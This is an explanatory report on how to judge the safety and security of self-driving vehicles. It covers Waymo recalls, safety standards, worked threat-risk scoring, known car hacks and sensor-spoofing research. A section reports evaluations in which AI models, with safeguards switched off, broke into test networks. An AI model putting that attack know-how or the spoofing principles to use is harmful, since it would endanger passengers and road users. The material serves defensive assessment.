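# Attacks, safety failures and open problems in autonomous vehicles: how to judge whether a self-driving vehicle is safe and secure

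## How an autonomous vehicle works and what must be shown about it

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated system does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human expected to take over immediately. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which people hail by phone and which arrive with no one in the driver's seat. A driver-assistance system, by contrast, steers and brakes while a human stays responsible and must watch the road. The two share sensors and much of their software, and news reports often confuse them, but they raise different safety questions. The safety of driver assistance depends partly on whether the human will catch the system's mistakes. A robotaxi has no human driver to catch them, so someone has to judge beforehand whether it is safe enough on its own and secure enough against attack.

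### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a well-documented fleet, partly because recalls require it to count its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently every one Waymo operates. A month earlier, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the number at about 4,000 and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities in September. A city on such a list may at first be open only to people who signed up early. San Diego and Tampa, for example, opened to anyone with the app in mid-October, according to the 14 October post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

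Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to data from the state's utilities regulator summarized by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Roughly two in three of its trips are therefore in California, which gives the state's regulators a lot of influence.

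Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, publishes distances more readily than car counts. By October it was operating or testing in 30 cities and had logged more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, including about 34 million in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese news report on Baidu's results. Those totals do not separate driverless cars from cars with a safety driver aboard. Uber had autonomous vehicles in its app in 7 cities in August and expected as many as 15 by the end of the year, according to Yildirim (2026), in *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*. In September, soon after Tesla's Cybercab reached the streets, federal regulators opened a review of the process and data Tesla had used to self-certify the vehicle (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*). Counts of cars, trips, cities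 and kilometres cannot be converted into one another, so any ranking of these companies by size is approximate.

### From a sensor reading to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead. Firm braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in v²/2a, or about 10 metres. That leaves 15 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for everything that must happen before the brakes take effect.

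In the standard design, this work runs through a chain of modules. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the chain in two surveys of attacks on sensors, both titled *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a structured survey. The surveys group the modules slightly differently, with Khan and colleagues putting localization and prediction inside planning, but the modules do the same work in both.

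The vehicle first senses its surroundings with cameras, LiDAR and radar. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 0.8". LiDAR fires infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. A pulse takes about 170 nanoseconds to reach an object 25 metres away and return, and each echo becomes one point (x, y, z) in a cloud. Automotive radar sends out a radio wave of steadily changing frequency. The difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and its echo gives the distance, and the Doppler shift gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. This pedestrian is hard for radar to pick out because someone crossing at right angles barely approaches or recedes, apart from the car's own motion, so speed alone will not separate the person from the vans.

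Satellite positioning and inertial sensors do a different job, which is to locate the car itself.

| Sensor | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Cheap, high resolution; picks up signs, colours and lane markings | Low light; distance only by inference; adversarial patterns can mislead the network behind it |
| LiDAR | Precise distance and shape, all round the car | Heavy rain and fog scatter the pulses; forged pulses can add phantom points |
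| Radar | Direct measurement of speed; works in rain and fog | Coarse detail, especially in angle |
| Satellite positioning | Absolute position under open sky | Tunnels and tall buildings; forged signals |
| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rotation, many times a second, with no outside signal | Small errors pile up with time |

No sensor covers every case, so developers combine them, which is called sensor fusion. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data. The software uses the known positions of the sensors to project the LiDAR points onto the camera image, and one network processes both together. This requires precise calibration and a lot of computing. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and the system then matches the lists. A common test projects the LiDAR box into the image and divides the area it shares with the camera's box by the total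 area the two boxes cover. If the result is above a set threshold, the system counts them as one object. Suppose the camera detects a person's head and shoulders over a van's bonnet while LiDAR gets four points. The boxes may not overlap enough, and some rule then has to settle the disagreement. Khan and colleagues stress that this rule is a new dependency, which can fail and which an attacker can target.

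Localization estimates the car's position, often to within centimetres, by combining satellite and inertial data and comparing the surroundings with a detailed map. Satellite positions can be wrong by metres between tall buildings. Inertial sensors can track the car's movement for a while without them, but a constant error b in measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.05 m/s² therefore becomes 2.5 metres after ten seconds, which is most of a lane's width. A position error that large can lead the car to place a pedestrian on the pavement when the person is standing in its lane.

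Each detection covers a single moment, so tracking links detections from successive frames into one moving object with a speed and a direction. If the sensors deliver ten frames a second and the tracker requires three to confirm an object, confirmation takes roughly 0.3 of the 1.3 seconds. Requiring fewer frames would save time but make the car brake more often for objects that aren't there.

Prediction then estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, perhaps still crossing or waiting at the edge of the van. Errors grow at this stage. For example, a mistake of 0.5 m/s in walking speed puts the predicted position off by 1.5 metres after three seconds. Planning chooses the path and speed, which might mean braking, or moving over if the next lane is free. Control turns that choice into steering and braking commands.

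Each module relies on the output of the one before, so the car can hit a pedestrian whom the perception software misses. But many errors never affect how the car moves. If the camera's network misses the pedestrian in one frame, the tracker still estimates where the pedestrian is, and the car drives as it would have anyway. Zhang and colleagues build their survey on the point that a sensor error matters for safety only if it survives fusion and the later modules and changes the car's motion. A component-level success, where one part gives a wrong output, is therefore much weaker evidence of danger than a vehicle-level success, where the vehicle behaves differently as a result.

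### One network instead of a chain

An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that maps sensor data to a path or controls, without separate hand-built modules. Developers train it largely on recorded driving, so it learns to respond to a pedestrian between vans from many similar moments, without the bounding box, track and predicted path that engineers specify in a modular system. This appeals to developers because less information is lost than when one module passes its results to the next. A modular perception system may pass on only the pedestrian's position and a label, even when a turn of the head was the best clue to what would happen next.

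A single network is harder to assess than a modular system. In a modular car, an engineer can check whether the software missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and predicted the wrong movement. A single network may offer no obvious place to look. Some developers use models that write out their reasoning (vans ahead, someone may step out, slow down) along with the path. A reviewer can read this reasoning, but it is another output of the network and can be sensible even when the path is bad.

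In practice, developers combine these designs, for example by putting hand-written checks behind a learned planner. The distinction still affects which evidence applies to a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving, so their findings on how errors pass from one module to another would need new tests before being applied to end-to-end vehicles.

### Levels, operating conditions and the safe stop

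SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the system at most assists a human driver, who must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the human may look away but has to take over on request. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system must also cope by itself when something goes wrong, but only within its stated conditions. A level 5 system would not be limited to stated conditions.

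A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, including roads, speeds and weather. Companies usually widen this domain in steps. A 4 August post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described driverless testing on Dallas freeways as the last step before passengers could ride there.

Regulators can narrow it too. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. Popa recounts that three cars entered a closure on US 101 on 5 November, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. Rivers reports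 eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury.

The episode exposes a weakness in relying on stated conditions. A company can leave freeways off the map, but not a closure that a road crew set up an hour ago. The car has to detect that change from its own sensor data, and if the software fails to detect the closure signs, it also has no cue to stop.

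When the system does detect that it has left its domain, or that a part has failed, it needs a fallback, usually a controlled stop. SAE calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops, and is much lower on a quiet side street than in a live freeway lane or across the exit of a fire station. Operators also have remote assistance staff, who advise a driverless vehicle when it cannot decide what to do. Their advice takes seconds to arrive, which is too slow for a case like the pedestrian between the vans, where the vehicle had only 1.3 seconds to respond.

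### What if a part breaks, what if nothing breaks, what if someone attacks

An assessor has to answer all three of these questions, and an international standard frames each one.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, whether caused by worn-out hardware or by software errors. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could control it. The rating determines how strict the development work must be. Controllability ratings have traditionally assumed a driver who could brake or steer out of trouble, so an assessor can give much less credit for controllability when there is no driver.

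ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in what the system can do even when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking it. The work consists largely of finding the road situations that make a shortfall dangerous, and there is always a concern that nobody has thought of some of them.

ISO/SAE 21434 addresses attacks. It covers cybersecurity engineering from design to the end of a vehicle's life and includes a procedure for analysing threats. Attack probabilities are harder to estimate than failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a connector fails from data on thousands of connectors, but attackers choose the weak spot and change methods when a defence is added.

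A car might drive through a stop sign at 40 km/h for several reasons. A damaged cable might have frozen the camera image without the monitoring software detecting it, which is a fault. The camera might have worked perfectly, but the network failed to recognise the sign because a branch covered half of it, the sun was low, and the training data included few signs like that. This is a functional insufficiency. Or someone might have stuck an adversarial patch on the sign, a printed pattern designed to make the network misread it. A witness would describe the same event in each case, but the remedies have little in common. Replacing the cable would not help the network recognise a half-hidden sign, and training it on more pictures of such signs may not protect it against the patch.

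Real cases are seldom this easy to classify. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The regulator's letter on that June recall, NHTSA (2026), says only that the software may allow the vehicle to enter a closed zone. Nothing in the letter points to an attacker or a broken part. But an outsider cannot tell whether this was a software fault, where the code departed from its specification, or a functional insufficiency, where the specification did not deal properly with such closures.

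An earlier recall shows that a car can detect the signal and still respond to it wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had responded to the bus, so they would have passed a test of whether they could detect one.

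Attacks make these categories even harder to separate, because many of them exploit an existing shortfall. The patch on the stop sign works because the network relies on image features that a human driver would ignore. Some other pattern, such as a stray sticker or a shadow, might cause the same error without an attacker. A team that treats the patch only as a security problem could miss that.

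## Listing the ways a vehicle can be attacked

The patch on the stop sign endangers only the cars that pass it, while someone who broke into an operator's servers might reach every car in the fleet. An assessor therefore needs to list the possible attacks and rank them. ISO/SAE 21434 calls this procedure threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA.

In many countries the law requires this work. Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, a manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type exhaustively, and an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done so. The manufacturer must also keep the assessment current and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The regulation has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great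 Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne. The United States, where most of Waymo's cars run, has not joined the agreement behind the regulation and has no equivalent approval step.

### A worked example: false advice to a stopped car

Suppose a robotaxi stops at a row of cones and sends remote assistance a request to continue. An attacker impersonates the staff and replies that the closed lane is open.

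The assessor first draws a boundary around the system. Here it contains the car's communications unit, the cellular connection, the operator's servers and the staff's workstations. The assessor then names the assets inside the boundary and the damage that would follow if each lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the advice loses its integrity, a car may drive into a work zone and hit someone. If the link goes down, cars that need help stand still in traffic. If the video feed leaks, strangers could see where passengers get in and out.

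The next step is to list the threats, meaning the actions that could cause the damage. Many teams use a checklist called STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, applied the procedure to the driving computer of a planned level 4 public transport vehicle. Their software tool generated 550 threats, which they cut to 40 by removing duplicates and any threat that existing controls could adequately handle. Deciding which threats the controls could handle takes judgement, so expert opinion shaped the list before anyone rated the attacks.

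For each remaining threat, the assessor works out attack paths. False advice could come from a hijacked staff account, a break-in at the server, an impostor on the cellular connection or a tampered communications unit in the car. Each path gets a feasibility rating. The standard leaves the method open, and Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, offer one that is easy to follow. It scores four parameters from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks. An outsider might score the break-in at the server like this:

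| Parameter | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise needed | Expert | 1 |
| Knowledge of the system needed | Sensitive, since the operator does not publish its design | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Large: reachable from anywhere, but only when a car has asked for advice | 2 |
| Equipment needed | Standard, an ordinary computer | 3 |

The sum is 7 out of a possible 12, or 0.58, which HEAVENS 2.0 rates as Low feasibility. Low covers scores from 0.30 up to 0.60, Medium from 0.60 up to 0.80, and High 0.80 or more.

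Impact has four parts: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Each scores 0, 1, 10 or 100, because each step up is meant to be much worse than the last. With the weights that Benyahya and colleagues report for the standard, and scaled as in HEAVENS 2.0 to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

I = [10(safety + financial) + operational + privacy] / 2200.

A possible death scores 100 for safety. With 10 for financial loss, 10 for disrupted service and 0 for privacy, the weighted total is 1110 out of 2200, or 0.50, which is above the 0.45 threshold for Severe. The HEAVENS 2.0 risk matrix gives Low feasibility and Severe impact a risk value of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Lautenbach and colleagues suggest that in most cases only values of 1 and 2 are acceptable.

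The operator can now avoid the risk by giving up remote assistance, share it through insurance or contracts, accept it with written reasons, or reduce it, which is the usual choice. Suppose the operator adds strong authentication, so that only a team of experts with the most closely guarded knowledge could forge a message. The scores for expertise and knowledge drop to 0, but the other two stay at 2 and 3, and 5/12 is still Low. In these tables, any attack that someone can carry out from anywhere with an ordinary computer rates at least Low, so the risk stays at 4 however good the cryptography is.

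To bring it down to 2, the operator has to reduce the impact to Moderate. It could program the car to treat advice as a suggestion, check that advice against the car's own sensors, and go no faster than walking pace through anything the car had judged closed. The feasibility rating can't go any lower, partly because the scale is coarse. Limiting what a message can make the car do is still good engineering, because it also protects against a tired employee who gives the wrong advice.

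A more serious weakness of the scales is that they can give an attack on a single car the same rating as an attack on Waymo's whole fleet, because one death already scores 100 for safety. HEAVENS 2.0 allows extra categories, and Lautenbach and colleagues add one for the fleet owner's financial loss in their example of a truck's speed limiter. A robotaxi operator would need a similar category for the number of cars that one attack could affect.

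The scores also depend heavily on which experts take part. Benyahya and colleagues say that six of the procedure's seven steps depend on expert opinion. They propose an "objectivity index", the average of four scores between 0 and 1 for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measuring tools and impartiality. The index makes doubts visible, but the experts assign those four scores themselves, so a confident but mistaken team can still get a high index.

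### Entry points inside the car

The regulation's Annex 5 is a ready-made checklist of threats, but it was clearly written with ordinary cars in mind. Its examples of remotely operated functions are keys, immobilisers and charging points. It has no entry for staff who advise driverless cars, for the detailed maps those cars rely on, or for the data used to train their neural networks. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an assessor has to add these three to the list.

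A car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over shared wiring. On the most common type of network, the CAN bus, a message carries no proof of who sent it, so a compromised computer can imitate the brake controller. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in next-generation standards for in-vehicle networks that could let an attacker take control of important driver-assistance functions. It also reports that the standards' core rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known weakness of the older versions. Under Annex 5, a vehicle must verify the messages it receives from other vehicles, but manufacturers need only consider measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network.

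An attacker first has to get onto that network, and the best-known case began with the cellular connection. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They entered through the infotainment system, which runs the screen and the radio, and from there interfered with the transmission and, at low speed, the brakes. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The attack succeeded at the vehicle level, and a feasibility rating can miss how much easier such an attack is to repeat. The researchers needed great skill and many months for the first car, but would have needed much less effort for the next one with the same software.

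More than a decade later, attackers can still reach the driving functions of some cars through the infotainment system. In November 2026 a team including Yanbo Xu and Haojin Zhu published attacks on two BYD models and one from Lynk & Co. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars*, reports that they manipulated driver-assistance functions by compromising only the infotainment system, and intercepted traffic between car and cloud to monitor the car's data remotely. These were researchers' demonstrations, but criminals have also taken an interest in infotainment systems. Kovacs (2026), in *First Malware Built Specifically for Car Head Units Fuels Botnet*, describes what appears to be the first malware designed for them. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky linked it to BadBox, a network of millions of hijacked devices. Criminals can use a car's internet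 connection for a botnet without interfering with its driving functions.

Physical access matters more for a robotaxi than for a private car. A passenger can sit alone for half an hour within reach of any port left in the cabin, and can book another ride the next day. Cabin cameras and named accounts discourage tampering, though an attacker could book with a stolen account. Mechanics, cleaners and depot staff have longer access and legitimate reasons to be there.

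### Servers, portals and updates

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology compared 413 automotive software flaws reported between 2022 and 2024 with those of the previous decade. The weaknesses had shifted from the car's own computers to connected apps and cloud services, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*. *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports that more than a third of the flaws came from external apps, websites and cloud services. *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) prominently cautions that the study counted reported flaws, not hacked cars. The shift may partly reflect where researchers look, since testing a website is cheaper than taking a car apart.

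The portal flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2025 show how little an attacker may need. In September 2024 the researcher Sam Curry and colleagues disclosed that weaknesses in Kia's web systems had let them remotely find a car, unlock it and start its engine, knowing only its number plate. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed a similar flaw in Subaru's employee portal, which also gave them a year of the car's location history. In August 2025 Eaton Zveare described an unnamed carmaker's dealer portal that exposed customers' data and let an intruder unlock cars through a phone app. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies, which fixed them.

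Unlike the Jeep attack, none of these three cases reached the steering or brakes of a moving car. They exposed doors, engine start, location and personal data. That access is serious for someone hiding from a violent partner, but it would normally get a low safety score. Keeping intruders away from the steering and brakes is less reassuring with a driverless car, because the operator's servers set its destination. An intruder who could send false trip requests might direct hundreds of cars to one street without touching their driving software, which would still work correctly.

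Software updates give an attacker even wider reach, because an update is supposed to change how the car behaves. Annex 5 lists forged updates, stolen signing keys, software altered before a sound update process begins, and attacks that block a needed update. An update system that can repair thousands of cars overnight could spread a malicious change just as quickly. The public evidence is mostly threat lists and laboratory work, and there is no well-documented case of an attacker changing a car fleet's driving software this way. Maps often arrive through the same servers, so the same signatures and access controls can protect them, but a signature won't reveal a false lane closure that someone entered before the operator signed the map.

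### Other vehicles, suppliers and training data

Cars can also receive messages from other cars and from roadside equipment. Some contain simple data, such as a position and a speed. In shared perception, a car combines its own view with part of what another vehicle's sensors have detected. This could reveal the pedestrian between the vans early if a car across the street has a clear line of sight. The survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) warns that one compromised component can spread errors to several vehicles at once. It describes jamming, which blocks the messages, and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles.

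Annex 5 requires a vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. This stops an outsider with a radio, but a compromised car with valid credentials can still sign a false report. To detect this, the receiving car would have to compare the report with its own sensor data, which is impossible for places it cannot see. Checking is even harder in the dominant form of shared perception, because the vehicles exchange a neural network's intermediate features instead of detected objects that an engineer could inspect. The survey lists real-world validation among the open problems. For a robotaxi that drives mainly on its own sensors, messages from other vehicles are a less concerning entry point today than the operator's servers.

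Suppliers provide sensors, chips, communications units and a lot of software. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage supplier-related risks, and its annex lists parts deliberately built to enable an attack as a threat. An operator that buys cars from one company and fits its own driving system depends on both companies' suppliers, and may not be allowed to see all the code.

Mechanics and network engineers can easily overlook training data as an entry point for attacks. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide attacks on a car's vision into those on its data, its model and its inputs. In data poisoning, an attacker slips misleading examples into the training set so that the finished network makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. The network may still perform well on ordinary tests, because the mistake appears only when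 a particular pattern is present. An attacker who targets the model might steal a copy of it or alter its logic. Attacks on the inputs, such as patches and forged laser pulses, need separate examination because they require no break-in.

In *From Mechanical Lock-Picking to Autonomous Driving Deception*, a survey covering everything from door locks to driving software, Lounis (2026) calls the research fragmented, with many studies confined to one subsystem. This makes the evidence hard to combine, because an attack path may run through several subsystems, as it did in the Jeep.

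### Has anyone maliciously hacked a driverless fleet?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known, confirmed case of a malicious attacker breaking into a driverless fleet's systems and changing how its cars drive. But people have interfered with robotaxis in cruder ways. In San Francisco in 2023, for example, activists stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which needed no expertise.

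Concern about hacking is therefore about what may happen. In the Taiwanese news report *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全* (林, 2026), Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, calls hacking the biggest risk for driverless taxis. Kockelman still expects them to be safer than human drivers, and describes malware that forces vehicles to stop until someone has fixed the problem. Stopping a fleet is a more modest attack than driving it into crowds, and probably an easier one, though hundreds of stopped cars could block ambulances.

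The clean record is weak evidence of good security. Driverless fleets have been large for only a short time, and an attacker who wants money has easier targets. A failed or minor break-in might also never become public. Even under Regulation 155, the yearly reports on new attacks go to the approval authority or its technical service, and nobody has to publish them.

### When expertise is no longer scarce

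The server break-in was rated Low partly because it needed an expert, an assumption that recent AI models have weakened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether AI models could find and exploit a route through it unaided. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit such use in the public version. According to its blog post on the test, no defenders were active and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

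In another evaluation, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

Neither result is about vehicles, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well current models attack a complete car or a robotaxi fleet. The AISI result probably applies best to the operator's offices and servers, which resemble the network in the test. It applies much less to an embedded brake controller, where an attacker may need the hardware on a bench. But the Gothenburg findings suggest that a growing share of automotive flaws are in websites and cloud services, where the models have already proved capable.

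In the worked example, if an AI model lets a proficient attacker do an expert's work, the expertise score rises from 1 to 2 and the total from 7 to 8. The new total gives 0.67, which is Medium, and raises the risk value from 4 to 5. If the model can also reconstruct part of the unpublished design, the knowledge score rises too. AI also shortens the time an attack takes, a factor that the standard lists but HEAVENS 2.0 leaves out.

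There are reasons not to raise every rating at once. Public models have safeguards, although these matter less once comparable models are free to download. AISI found that such open-weight models trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that they might not match the leading models' most recent jumps in ability. A model also cannot make a car ask for advice more often. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but this helps only if they can repair the flaws quickly. A company can often fix a server in a day, but a flaw in an in-vehicle network standard may stay in cars for their whole working life.

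The same change matters less for the version of the remote assistance link with strong authentication. Expertise could rise from 0 to 2 and the total would still be 7 out of 12, or Low, as long as attackers could not get the keys. With the car's own limits on how it responds to advice, the risk value would stay at 2. An assessor can test any rating by raising the expertise score by two and checking which protections still hold. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to check whether their measures remain effective against new threats, so an assessment that still depends on skilled attackers being scarce should be revised.

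## Judging attacks on sensors and perception

A roadside laser, a printed pattern or a radio transmitter can mislead a car without anyone breaking into its systems, because it reaches the sensors through the same channels as ordinary light and echoes. Papers on these attacks often report success rates above 90%, but most of these figures measure something much narrower than how often a car would go wrong on a public road. An assessor who copied them into a risk assessment would rate nearly every sensor attack as highly feasible.

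### What to look for in an attack paper

The answers to these questions are usually in a paper's methods section, and they matter more than the success rate in its abstract.

- Which hardware did the researchers attack? University laboratories often use LiDAR models from the 2010s, which lack features that now make forgery harder. For an attack on an AI model, the model's version matters in the same way.
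- Was the target moving? An aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so success against a parked sensor says little about a passing car.
- What did the attacker have to know? It might be the sensor model, the vehicle's route or the instructions inside its software. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in a third survey titled *SoK*, warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack.
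- How many trials were there, and what counted as one? If an attack works in all of n independent runs, the true success rate p could still be as low as the solution of pⁿ = 0.05, at 95% confidence. That is 47% for 4 runs and 97% for 100. Hundreds of video frames from one run are not hundreds of trials.
- How often did the system fail with no attack at all?
- Did the target rely on one sensor or several?
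- Did the vehicle move differently, or did one component give a wrong output? An attack usually has to last to have any effect on driving. Zhang and colleagues rate one that works in fewer than 90% of frames as only moderately continuous.

### Cameras: patches, projections and glare

To design an adversarial patch, an attacker searches for the pattern δ that makes a chosen wrong label y as likely as possible, averaged over many views t of the object x:

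max over δ of E_t [ P(y | t(x + δ)) ].

Averaging over different distances, angles and lighting makes an adversarial patch work in print, because a pattern tuned to a single photograph tends to fail when any of these changes.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their network classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. Testing with a moving camera was an advance at the time, but the researchers had trained the network themselves and knew its internals, and no driving software acted on its output. Similar patches are often much less effective against the sign recognition in cars on sale.

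Attackers can also use light instead of a sticker, which leaves nothing behind. In 2020 researchers at Ben-Gurion University projected a figure of a person onto the road, and a Tesla using driver assistance slowed down for it. The attack changed the behavior of a whole commercial vehicle, though not a driverless one. In 2024 another team shone an infrared laser on traffic signs. People cannot see infrared light, but some cameras record it. In outdoor tests from a moving vehicle, the attack fooled sign recognition at least 80.5% of the time, but the team had chosen the cameras for their sensitivity to infrared.

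An attacker can also dazzle the camera. Each pixel can register only so much light, and beyond that limit it outputs its maximum value whatever is in front of it. Xiao and colleagues find that dazzling a camera requires no knowledge of the sensor, works from more than 10 metres away and costs little. The main difficulty is keeping the beam on a distant lens. A dazzled camera also produces an obviously bad image, which monitoring software can detect much more easily than a plausible false sign.

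### Radar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors

A transmitter that imitates a radar's wave with a small frequency offset f creates an echo at a false distance, R = cf/2S, where c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the wave's frequency changes. A further shift in frequency gives the echo a false speed. The strongest demonstration is probably MadRadar, which a team from Duke University presented in 2024. Their prototype worked out a radar's settings in real time, so the attacker did not need to know them beforehand. It could then add, hide or move objects in the radar's output, although a car that also had cameras and LiDAR might have rejected the false readings.

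A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An error of 10 nanoseconds in one arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 3 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false copies and gradually shift the calculated position. In 2013 a University of Texas team used this method to steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission.

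Unlike a yacht at sea, which has little else to check its position against, a robotaxi compares satellite data with LiDAR and inertial measurements. In 2020 Shen and colleagues tested an attack called FusionRipper on the software that combines these measurements in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They found moments when the other sensors were uncertain and the software relied heavily on satellite data. With suitable settings and two minutes to run, the attack pushed the car's estimated position off the road in at least 97% of cases. This is a strong result against a system that combines several sensors, but the researchers simulated the false signals on recorded drives and did not transmit any to a moving car.

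Accelerometers and gyroscopes contain tiny masses on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes them vibrate. The electronics take readings at fixed intervals, so a fast vibration can look like a slow movement, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. With f_s readings a second, a vibration at frequency f shows up at |f − k·f_s|, where k is the nearest whole number to f/f_s. For example, if a sensor is read 100 times a second and its mass vibrates 1,001 times a second, the sensor appears to sway once a second. Even a small false acceleration can soon put the vehicle's estimated position off by metres.

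To attack a sensor with sound, attackers need to know the pitch at which it resonates, and they usually need a bulky amplifier. The longest range that Xiao and colleagues found for sound attacks on sensors other than microphones was 7.7 metres. A car passing at 40 km/h would be within that range for less than a second and a half. Xiao and colleagues also report that ordinary electromagnetic interference seldom affects the sensor's tiny moving parts directly, perhaps because they are too small to pick up the waves. The wires that carry the readings are easier to disturb, but most such attacks have a short range and require expensive equipment.

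### LiDAR spoofing, from the laboratory to a private road

A basic LiDAR accepts any sufficiently strong pulse of the right wavelength as an echo. Since a delay of Δt means a distance of cΔt/2, a false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds before the real one places a point 1.5 metres too close. In an injection attack, the attacker times many such pulses to create the appearance of an object that isn't there, which requires knowing where the sensor is pointing at each instant. A removal attack needs less precision, because a rapid stream of strong pulses swamps the real echoes and scatters the points that outlined a person or a car into noise.

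Early work took place in laboratories. In 2019, Cao and colleagues measured how many false points a laser could insert and used the results to alter recorded LiDAR scans. Their attack made Baidu's Apollo software detect a nonexistent obstacle in about 75% of cases, and in simulation the false obstacle could make the car brake. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks of that period could inject a few hundred points.

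In 2024 a team from Keio University and the University of California, Irvine, measured nine LiDAR models, old and new. On a suitable sensor they could falsify 99% of the points across 83 degrees of the view, about 7,000 points. Their removal attack erased nearly everything within 80 degrees. But many newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses, which prevents an attacker from arranging false points into a chosen shape. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepting an echo only if the gap matches. The removal attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting. Manufacturers had introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other.

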